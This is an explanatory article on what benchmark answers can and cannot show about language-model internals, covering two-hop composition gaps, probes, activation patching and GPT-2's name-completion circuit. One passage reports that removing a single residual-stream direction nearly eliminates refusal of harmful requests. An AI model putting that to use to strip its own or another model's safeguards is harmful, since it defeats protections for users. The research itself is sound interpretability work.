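# What answers to synthetic prompts can and cannot show about knowledge and mechanisms inside language models

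## Why the same answers can come from different internal computations

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. A model's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the program predicts a very large body of text well. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the finished model uses to answer a question such as what the capital of Peru is.

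Researchers who want to know those steps can ask the model questions and record its answers, which is called behavioural testing. They can also inspect and alter the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, which is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods of this second approach. Behavioural testing takes far less work, and many conclusions about the inside of a model rest on it alone. Typically, an experimenter builds a set of questions from a template, finds that the model fails them, and reports that the model lacks a piece of knowledge or cannot combine two pieces that it has.

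A synthetic prompt is a question that an experimenter builds from a template or rule. The experimenter can vary its parts and knows its correct answer. Two-hop questions, which link two facts in sequence, are a common type. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the intermediate answer, John Lennon, is called the bridge entity. Whether answers to such questions reveal anything about the model's mechanism, the internal steps that produce its output, depends on how many different mechanisms would have produced the same answers.

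### From prompt to answer in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers computed in the layers are called activations, and they change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay the same after training.

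Each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between positions in the text: it consists of parallel units called attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every earlier position (and for the current one), then adds a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, to the current position. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming features and with retrieving facts. Neither part erases what it receives. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, so that for layer ℓ

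h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h stands for the residual stream and the formula leaves out some rescaling. The state after the last layer is therefore the original token vectors plus everything that any layer has added. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

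Suppose the model must answer the Imagine question without chain of thought, writing out no intermediate steps. It must then produce the first token of the answer in a single pass through its layers. If it reaches the answer by first identifying John Lennon, some layer must represent him early enough, and in a usable form, for later layers to retrieve the fact about his spouse. If the model had first written "the performer is John Lennon", the name would have become part of its input, and any reader could have seen it. Without that sentence, Lennon, the bridge entity, can exist only as a pattern in the activations, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether that pattern was there.

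### What a constructed question controls

Experimenters use synthetic prompts because questions collected from users vary in too many ways at once. With a template, they can change the song while keeping the wording, generate thousands of cases with known answers, and withhold chosen combinations from training.

The dataset SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar of 13 words can generate, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. The simplest test withholds a random share of the commands from training. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that this test demands little. Even when the experimenters withheld 98 per cent of the training material, every test command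 without an "and" still appeared in training, eight times on average. A harder test shows the network one word only on its own during training and then asks for that word in combinations. But other researchers argued that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score even on SCAN as a whole, with no structured internal representation.

Comparative psychologists met the same problem earlier. In one task, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and must choose, from two other pairs, the one whose shapes also match each other. Experiments showed that certain animals succeeded by responding to the amount of variety in the display rather than by grasping "same" and "different". Vegner and colleagues conclude that success on a test is evidence of an ability only if the test requires that ability. Failure on a well-designed test is also ambiguous, because the system may lack the internal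 representation or may have it but be unable to use it, for instance because another part of the system intervenes before the output. Vegner and colleagues hold that only examining the internals can distinguish between these explanations.

### Two systems that agree on every stored song

For example, two systems must name the mother of the singer of a given song. System A has a list of songs with their singers and a list of singers with their mothers. Given song S, it computes mother(singer(S)) by finding the singer, Ada, writing "Ada" into an internal slot, and then looking up Ada's mother, Ruth. System B has the same two lists but uses them only when someone asks just who sings a song or just who a singer's mother is. For the combined question, it computes table(S) by looking up the song in a third list, which pairs each song with its singer's mother, and it leaves the slot empty.

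If B's table is correct, the two systems give the same answers about every song in it, so asking about those songs again will not distinguish them.

A new song can distinguish the two systems. Suppose Ada releases N, and the experimenter tells both systems that she sings it but does not add N to B's table. Asked for the mother of N's singer, A answers "Ruth". B fails, although it can name the singer of N and the mother of Ada when asked separately. Researchers call the share of such failures the composition gap. Outputs alone can therefore show that a system that keeps answering correctly on songs like N does not rely only on stored song-to-mother pairs, provided that guessing is unlikely to succeed and the pairs are really absent from storage. The experimenter can guarantee absence in a toy system, but it is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web, which is one reason why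 some experiments use invented facts.

System C checks the song-to-mother table first. Only when the table has no entry does it look up the singer and then the singer's mother. It gives the same answer as A on every song, old or new. A correct answer on N therefore shows that C can combine two facts, but not that it did so for S.

To learn more, the experimenter has to change something inside the system. While the system is working on song S, the experimenter replaces the contents of the singer slot with "Ben", whose mother is Clara. System A now outputs "Clara", because its next step depends on the slot. B and C still output "Ruth". On song N, where C uses the singer to find the answer, the same change makes C output "Clara" too. A variant of B fills the slot with the singer's name on every question, but no later step uses the slot.

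| System | Answer on S | Answer on N | Slot content on S | Answer on S after "Ben" is written into the slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two steps | Ruth | Ruth | Ada | Clara |
| B: table only | Ruth | wrong | empty | Ruth |
| B with an unused slot | Ruth | wrong | Ada | Ruth |
| C: table first, two steps if needed | Ruth | Ruth | empty | Ruth |

### Trained networks that agree and differ inside

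Training produces such cases without anyone planning them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Networks trained on the same data learned different algorithms when their settings or random starting weights changed slightly. Some learned a procedure known from earlier work, called the Clock. Others learned a less intuitive one, called the Pizza, and some ran several procedures in parallel.

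He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two tiny networks whose outputs provably have exactly the same probabilities at one chosen delay after the input. In one network, the input reaches the output through all the other units. In the other, it travels along a single chain. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the networks apart. Recording one interior unit gives 20-to-1 odds on which network it is after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four. The proof covers only the chosen delay, so measuring at another time may distinguish the networks.

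In the same paper, He and colleagues also studied networks that had learned their task. Thirty recurrent networks, which process their input one symbol at a time, learned to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carries the answer in each network. A set qualified if copying its values from a run on another input made the network answer as if it had received that input more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The researchers ran a corresponding test on the attention heads of three language models from one family, all at least 99.9 per cent accurate at recalling the capitals of countries. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

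These counts are weaker evidence of different algorithms than the modular addition result. They depend on the threshold, and a set that succeeds 89 per cent of the time counts as a failure. At a threshold of 95 per cent, the count for one language model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. Still, accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this variation. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) relays a more familiar example that Rosa Cao of Stanford gave in a public discussion, in which two students pass the same exam, one because she understood the material and the other because she cheated.

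### Four claims, and the tools that bear on them

Papers on language models often slide between four statements, which for the song example would be these:

1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. An observer can read the singer's identity from the model's activations.
3. The singer's identity in the activations affects the answer.
4. The unmodified model reaches its answer by finding the singer and then the mother.

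The model's answers show whether it answers correctly, at least on questions like those in the test. Researchers have several methods for testing whether the singer's identity can be read from the model's internal computations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the singer's name, from the activations at some layer. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable there, though the classifier may be using something correlated with it. Low accuracy may only mean that the classifier was too simple. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much less accurate it is.

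The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix to it, as if the computation had ended there. This produces a ranking of words, and "Ada" may appear near the top long before the final answer does. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which is often untrue.

Patchscopes inserts an activation from one run into a run on a different prompt, written so that the model's continuation describes what the activation contains. One such prompt lists items paired with themselves ("cat → cat; 135 → 135") and ends in a placeholder, where the experimenter inserts the activation. The inserted activation may distort the model's processing, so the description can omit or garble what the activation contained. Patchscopes changes only the run on the second prompt, so it gives evidence about what the activation contains but leaves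 open whether the original computation used it.

Researchers test how a model's internal computation affects its answer by changing that computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If putting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the information may be elsewhere or a second copy of it may keep the answer the same.

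Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the behaviour persists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes several ways to do this, such as setting the activation to zero, an average, a random value or a value from another input. A value that the network never produces on its own may disturb steps unrelated to the behaviour being tested. Patching and ablation provide evidence about whether a component is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, but only relative to the state of the rest of the network.

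None of these methods establishes the fourth statement by itself. Suppose a system chooses its answer by vote, with three votes from the song-to-mother table and one from the route through the singer. An experimenter who runs song S and writes "Ben" into the singer slot at five times its normal strength will get "Clara", by five votes to three, and can truthfully report that the singer value affects the answer. But in every ordinary run, the table's three votes decide the answer. The task is harder in real networks because they have no labelled slots. The singer, if present, is a pattern spread over a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers, and it may occur at several positions and layers.

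### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a standard framework from the study of causation, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. They argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a request.

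On the rung of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0) and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the label, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal. An earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations at this layer and whether the model refuses.

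An intervention replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and leaves the remaining computation intact. The experimenter then compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value set by the experimenter. A difference shows that changing the activations at this point changes refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues state explicitly that this result does not identify "the" refusal mechanism, and that the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

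A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer holds only for that run, and extending it to other inputs requires a model of how the parts of the network depend on one another. Unlike a doctor treating a hospital patient, an experimenter can rerun the same case with the same prompt and weights, but it is still difficult to decide what else to hold fixed. For example, whether the vote-taking system "would have" answered correctly without the singer value depends on whether the table's vote is still counted.

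Joshi and colleagues count prompts among the things one can intervene on, so swapping song S for song N is an intervention on the input. The swap supports a causal claim about how the question affects the answer, which a correlation in collected data would not, but it doesn't show which internal value carried the effect. They compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet reveals it immediately.

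Research on refusal also shows that strong evidence from intervention can fall short of establishing a mechanism. In five language models, He and colleagues removed a single direction, meaning one particular pattern of numbers across the vector, from the residual stream. The models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4 per cent afterwards. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. It is hard to doubt that refusal in these models depends on the direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers refusal need not be the only or the complete representation of it.

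Research papers do not always distinguish these levels. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. That figure depends on how the study assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to the levels, and they attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

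## How the composition gap is measured, and what it leaves undecided

To measure the composition gap, an experimenter asks three questions about every item. For the song used earlier, these would be who performed "Imagine", who John Lennon's spouse is, and who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. Only items on which the model gets both single-hop questions right enter the calculation:

gap = (both hops right, two-hop question wrong) / (both hops right)

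Suppose the experimenter tests 1,000 items. The model answers both single-hop questions correctly on 600 of them. Of those 600, it gets the two-hop question right on 360 and wrong on 240, so the gap is 240/600, or 40 per cent. The calculation excludes the other 400 items, even if the model answers some of their two-hop questions correctly.

The gap is a share of the 600 items on which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, not of all 1,000, so it can grow while the model improves. A larger model might answer both single-hop questions correctly on 900 items and the two-hop question on 500 of those. It answers 140 more two-hop questions correctly than the smaller model, but its gap is 400/900, or 44 per cent, compared with the smaller model's 40 per cent. A model that answers both single-hop questions correctly on only 100 items, and the two-hop question on 60 of those, also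 has a 40 per cent gap.

### Sizes of the gap since GPT-3

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 and called it the "compositionality gap". They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that as the models in the 2022 study got larger, they improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, so the gap did not shrink.

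The composition gap shrinks in newer models but has not closed. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built 18 two-step tasks and compared a wide range of models on four of them, using 100 examples per task. The four tasks were translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park lies, and giving the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt showed ten inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input. For tasks that allow the steps in another order, an example counted only if the model also got those alternative steps right.

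| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second | Could write out reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% | neither |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% | neither |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% | only R1 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% | only o4-mini |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could each write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so their smaller gaps are weak evidence about composing without chain of thought. Khandelwal and Pavlick also warn against drawing strong conclusions from o4-mini's smaller gap, because OpenAI has not published how the model works and both OpenAI systems can use external tools. Among the Llama models, the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model than for the 70-billion-parameter one.

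These averages hide large differences between tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed to combine steps it could do separately in 20 to 100 per cent of examples, depending on the task, and it did not combine steps best on the tasks whose steps it knew best. The gap also depends on the prompt. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." before the examples, the gap fell more steeply with model size and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it, though a clear gap remained. Without the instruction, the model must infer the task from pairs such as 922 and 2044, and some of the measured gap may come from failing to do so.

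Accuracy on two-hop questions without chain of thought has risen substantially in other tests. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" He chose facts so that models should seldom succeed by memorising the combination or guessing a common answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. These figures can't go into the table above because they cover all questions, including those where the model may not have known one of the facts. There is also a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning, since Google offers no way to switch its reasoning off and Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly.

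The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini also depend on an addition to the prompt. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more text to process but no more information. Without these numbers, Opus 4 scored 17 per cent and Gemini 46, so an experimenter who had used only the plain prompt would have reported a much weaker ability in the same models. Opus 4's score also rose from 31 to 52 per cent when Greenblatt switched to facts he considered more prominent, while Gemini's fell slightly.

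### How testing a fact once can produce a gap

The standard measurement treats a fact as known if the model states it correctly once. A model might retrieve each of two such facts with probability 0.8 whenever a question requires it, independently of the other fact and of earlier attempts. Having answered both single-hop questions correctly, it would have to retrieve both facts again to answer the two-hop question. Even if it always combined the retrieved facts correctly, it would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The experimenter would therefore find a gap of 36 per cent even though the model has no difficulty in composing facts.

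A single-hop accuracy of 80 per cent need not have this effect. If the model always retrieves four fifths of the facts and never retrieves the rest, the single-hop questions remove every fact that it lacks, and a perfect composer shows no gap. What matters is how reliably the model retrieves the facts that pass. Let p be the retrieval probability of a given fact and E the average over all facts tested. For facts that have passed n independent tests, the average probability of success on the next attempt is

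E[pⁿ⁺¹] / E[pⁿ]

Suppose half the facts have p = 1 and half have p = 0.6, so that single-hop accuracy is again 80 per cent. After one test, the facts that passed have an average p of 0.85, and a perfect composer gets about 72 per cent of two-hop questions right. If each fact must pass four tests, the average rises to 0.95 and the two-hop success rate to 91 per cent, so the spurious gap falls from 28 to 9 per cent. Repetition helps because it filters out the unreliable facts. If every fact has p = 0.8, the ones that pass four tests are no more reliable than the others, and the gap stays at 36 per cent however often the experimenter asks.

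### Requiring stable knowledge of the parts

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied a filter of this kind in *Composition Collapse*. They asked about every fact in four different wordings and called a fact stable only if the model was right each time. They also asked each sub-question on its own. A combined question counted only if the model had passed both checks on all its parts. They call the share of these questions that the model still got wrong "residual composition failure".

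Their main benchmark has 390 questions about 79 historical facts. Each question, such as which of several events came first, requires combining between 2 and 11 facts. In the simplest case, the model compares two dates. It can look up each date independently, without a bridge entity, so what Yu and colleagues found applies to two-hop questions only by analogy.

Models had much less stable knowledge than a single correct answer suggests. Mistral-7B-Instruct was stable on 78.8 per cent of the individual tests, which Yu and colleagues convert to about 62 per cent for a pair of facts, close to the 64 per cent in the calculation above. Across models, the stability check removed between 15 and 44 per cent of the cases that had passed the sub-question check alone. Three base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, had so little stable knowledge that fewer than five cases qualified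 at any number of facts. For the other models, adding the stability check lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable knowledge had inflated the rate but did not account for most of the failures.

The remaining failure rates differed sharply between models with almost the same stability. On two-fact questions, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17 qualifying cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. With only 19 cases, the true rate for DeepHermes could plausibly be between about 24 and 71 per cent. On a larger set of 360 short questions, Qwen3 again failed none, Qwen2.5 failed 39 and DeepHermes failed 59, or 16 per cent. That still looks like a real difference in composing, but it is much smaller than the headline gap of 47 points between Qwen3 and DeepHermes.

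The residual failures also depend on how Yu and colleagues asked the questions. Their standard prompt told the models to write one to four sentences of reasoning, so the test allowed some chain of thought. On 122 qualifying questions, Qwen2.5 answered 26.2 per cent correctly with that prompt and 19.7 per cent when it could give only the answer. It declined to answer a quarter of the questions in the answer-only format, compared with 3.3 per cent in the standard format. Across three prompt formats, it gave the same answer to 24 of the 122 questions. When Qwen3 could reason at length, it solved 23 of 32 questions that it had failed in the standard format.

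Some answers recorded as failures were correct. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers, and in a check on 225 answers it accepted only 56 per cent of those that a human annotator judged correct. Yu and colleagues therefore describe their failure rates as upper bounds.

This test excluded questions about invented families, quantities and places. It was closed-book, meaning that the prompt supplied no facts, and the models had not been trained on the facts these questions required. No model recalled any of them. With no items on which a model recalled both parts, the gap is zero divided by zero, and a wrong answer shows only that the entities are new to the model.

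Yu and colleagues ran these questions on Qwen2.5 with the facts written in the prompt. Of 165 cases, 36 passed the sub-question check, and they report that the model failed 88.9 per cent of those. That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because their results for one type of spatial question conflict. They report an overall accuracy of 97 per cent on 33 cases of that type, which allows only one error, but they also list 11 failures among the 12 that passed the check.

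When a model is taught invented facts by training, the gap can be far too large for unstable retrieval to explain. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a small GPT-2 model correctly answered 93 per cent of single-hop questions about taught facts but only 1 per cent of two-hop questions. If it had retrieved facts at the single-hop rate and combined them perfectly, it would have answered roughly 86 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly.

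### Different prompts produce different activations

A result like that shows that the model fails to combine the facts under the conditions of the test, but not where in the computation it fails. The three questions are different prompts, so they produce different activations.

When a model completes "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon", this shows that the prompt produces final-layer activations that favour his name as the next word. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", different words come before the title, which can change how the model processes the title. The model also has to use Lennon as an intermediate result and then output a different name. A model that succeeds on the single-hop prompt may be unable to do this.

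The composition gap therefore does not establish an activation-level gap, meaning a measured shortfall inside the two-hop run on the same questions. At least five different internal states could lie behind the same wrong answer:

- The bridge entity never forms. No layer produces a representation of John Lennon while the model processes this prompt.
- The bridge entity forms too late. Lennon appears in the activations, but too few layers remain to look up his spouse, which is the explanation that Biran and colleagues explore in *Hopping Too Late* (2024).
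- The bridge entity forms in time, but later layers cannot use it. Balesni and colleagues suggest a reason in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024): a model that learns each fact separately learns to produce a name as an output in one case and to accept it as an input in the other, and the two representations may not match.
- The model computes the right answer, but another candidate beats it. If "Yoko Ono" ends up with a probability of 0.30 and "John Lennon" with 0.35, a program that always picks the likeliest answer prints the wrong one.
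- The model fails to retrieve one of the two facts on this occasion, although it retrieves the same fact when the question has another wording.

Only some of these states would count as an activation-level gap in the usual sense, where the bridge entity is missing or unusable. When the right answer scores just below another candidate, both hops may have worked. When retrieval is unstable, the problem is in recalling one of the facts, not necessarily in combining them. A gap of 40 per cent may also mix several of these states, because questions in the same test can fail for different reasons.

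*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which later layers often did not use a bridge entity that the model had correctly retrieved. This is evidence for one item on the list, at least in those models. It came from examining the models' internals and would not have been apparent from the size of their composition gap.

Wrong answers can narrow the possible explanations somewhat. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes three small models that correctly answered nearly all the single-hop questions in a set of 20 chains but only about half of the combined questions. A typical mistake was to give the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. The question doesn't contain the word "Denmark", so unless the model guessed it, the model must have derived it during that run. A failure to form the bridge entity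 is therefore an unlikely cause of such mistakes. The mistake doesn't show whether "Denmark" formed too late, was in an unusable form, or outscored "Copenhagen".

The same experiment shows that a model can answer a combined question correctly in one phrasing and fail it in another, with the same facts and the same weights. Gemma-3-1B answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly, and it got 11 of the 20 combined questions right in each of two phrasings, so the gap was 45 per cent both times. But it answered only 9 of the combined questions correctly in both phrasings. It got two others right only in the first phrasing, and another two only in the second.

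### What would establish a gap in the activations

To show an activation-level gap, an experimenter has to examine activations in the runs that make up the composition gap, where the model knew both hops but still answered wrongly. An average over all questions cannot show this, because it also includes questions the model gets right and facts it does not know.

Yang and colleagues ran into this limit when they examined both hops in Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase about the singer and recorded how strongly the activation favoured the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", a song by another singer, and compared the two scores. In the best layer, the prompt with the right song scored higher in 71 per cent of cases for the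 7-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the activation in the direction that raises Stevie Wonder's score, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At best, this happened in 64 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 61 per cent for the largest. Unlike the evidence for the first hop, the evidence for the second did not grow with model size.

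Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why the composition gap did not shrink in the GPT-3 models. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they measured across the whole set of prompts without singling out failures on known facts. They also studied a different family of models from GPT-3. Both tests cover one layer at a time, so Yang and colleagues expect to have missed some two-hop reasoning that spreads across layers.

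The experimenter also needs successful questions to compare with the failed ones, and the two groups should match in everything that might affect the measurement, such as the relations involved, the wording and how well known the entities are. When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled their tasks, they found clearer traces of the intermediate answer in correct cases than in incorrect ones. They attribute this difference mainly to an uneven mix of tasks. Within individual tasks, failed cases could show strong traces too.

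The measuring tool needs controls as well. If the logit lens finds no trace of John Lennon in a failed run, the experimenter has to know that it would have detected a representation of him if there were one, for instance because it detects one at the same position in matched runs that succeed. If the lens does find Lennon, it should rank him above other singers. Otherwise it may only be detecting that the question is about music.

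A difference between failed and successful runs could be a side effect of whatever caused the failure, and only an intervention can test that. In the failed "Imagine" run, the experimenter could replace an activation with one that represents Lennon, taken from a run in which the model used that representation successfully. If the answer changes to "Yoko Ono", the failed run was probably missing a usable representation of Lennon at that point. Inserting an activation that represents David Bowie should then lead to Bowie's spouse, and an equally large but meaningless change should not correct the answer. Without these two comparisons, the experimenter could not rule out that the inserted activation already contained the answer "Yoko Ono", or that any disturbance would have helped.

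Yu and colleagues tried a poorly matched intervention on Qwen3 that revealed little. They copied activations from the end of the prompt in successful runs into failed runs. None of their 160 attempts, spread over ten layers, made the model give the successful run's answer. But the successful runs used four-fact questions, while the failed runs used six-fact questions. The activations at that position were also almost identical in every run, probably because all the prompts ended with the same instructions, so there was little to transfer. Since the model wrote its reasoning after that position, the dates it needed may have appeared only later.

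A model could close the composition gap without forming a bridge entity, because it may link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, as System B does with its stored table. Khandelwal and Pavlick found many correct answers with no detectable trace of the intermediate answer. Since a model can answer questions of that kind without a detectable bridge entity, finding none in a failed run would not explain the failure.

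## What removing or restoring a component shows: the name-completion circuit in GPT-2

Inserting a representation of John Lennon into a failed run restores something the run may have lacked. An experimenter can also remove something from a successful run. These two tests can give opposite results for the same component. The best-studied example of this comes from a simpler task than two-hop questions.

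In the indirect object identification task, a language model reads an unfinished sentence, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and must supply the next word. Here that word is "Mary", the indirect object. Both names are in the prompt, so the model needs no facts about the world. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, finds the name. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use this account to test methods for finding mechanisms.

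### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They paired each of these clean prompts with a corrupted prompt that uses the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in the corrupted prompt, so it has no single right answer. An activation from the corrupted run therefore reflects the structure of the sentence but carries no information about Mary and John.

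To score a run, the researchers compare two logits, which are the scores that the model gives to words before it converts them into probabilities:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means that "Mary" is the more probable of the two names. Over 100,000 clean prompts the mean was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name was the more probable in 99.3 per cent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80 per cent for the same model, presumably because it used a stricter score. The logit difference compares only the two names, and the right name had a mean probability of only 49 per cent, so a patch can change the logit difference considerably without changing the word the model outputs.

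Researchers can patch activations in two directions. In noising, they remove a component's contribution by running the clean prompt, overwriting the component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and measuring how far the logit difference falls. In denoising, they restore the contribution by running the corrupted prompt, inserting the component's value from the clean run, and measuring how much of the preference for "Mary" returns.

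### Two components, four runs

A system with just two components, A and B, shows why the direction matters. Let Y(A, B) be its score, where 1 stands for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value. The clean run scores Y(1,1) = 1 and the corrupted run scores Y(0,0) = 0. Then:

removal effect of A = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

restoration effect of A = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

interaction = removal effect − restoration effect

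If either component, A or B, is enough for the right answer, the system still scores 1 after the experimenter removes A, because B is still working. Restoring A in the corrupted run brings the score back to 1. If the system needs both components, removing A reduces the score to 0, and restoring only A in the corrupted run leaves it at 0 because B still has its corrupted value. In a third system, each component adds half a point regardless of the other.

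| How A and B combine | Remove A | Restore A | Remove both | Sum of the two single removals | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both are required | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If removing A changes nothing, A may still be involved. A successful restoration shows that A is sufficient while the rest of the system has its corrupted values, but it does not show that the system needs A or that A is the only component that would have worked. A failed restoration also does not show that A does nothing, because A may be one of two parts that are both needed.

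Even all four runs can't show whether B contributes when A is intact. If either component is enough, A and B might both write "Mary" in an unmodified run, or B might write it only when A's contribution is missing. The scores are identical in both cases, so the experimenter has to examine what B outputs in the unmodified run.

Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still did the name-completion task well, except when they removed the first. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first together, the model could no longer do the task. Removing layers only one at a time would have suggested that almost none of them matter.

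### The circuit that the 2022 study proposed

In this literature, a circuit is a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them to the name-completion circuit. They proposed that these heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

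| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads | 9 | detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | lower the score of the name that the Name Movers copy |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | copy the name when the Name Movers are missing |

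The researchers worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream, whereas path patching changes it only along chosen routes, such as directly to the final scores without passing through another attention head. Patching the direct routes from three heads to the final scores sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 59 per cent of their attention to the indirect object. In a separate test, the name that such a head attended to was among the five words to which it gave the highest scores in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers therefore called the three heads Name Movers.

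They then looked for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend, and found the four S-Inhibition Heads. When they patched the route from these four into the Name Movers, the Name Movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The information coming from the earlier Duplicate Token and Induction Heads was mainly a position ("the repeated name came second") rather than the name itself. Altering only the position information produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that the researchers saw when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads, while altering only the name produced less than 8 per cent of it.

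Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average on corrupted prompts. The remaining circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They call this measure faithfulness, and they recognised that it cannot establish that the circuit is complete. If a model contains two circuits and either is enough to do the task, a researcher who has found only one will still get a perfect score.

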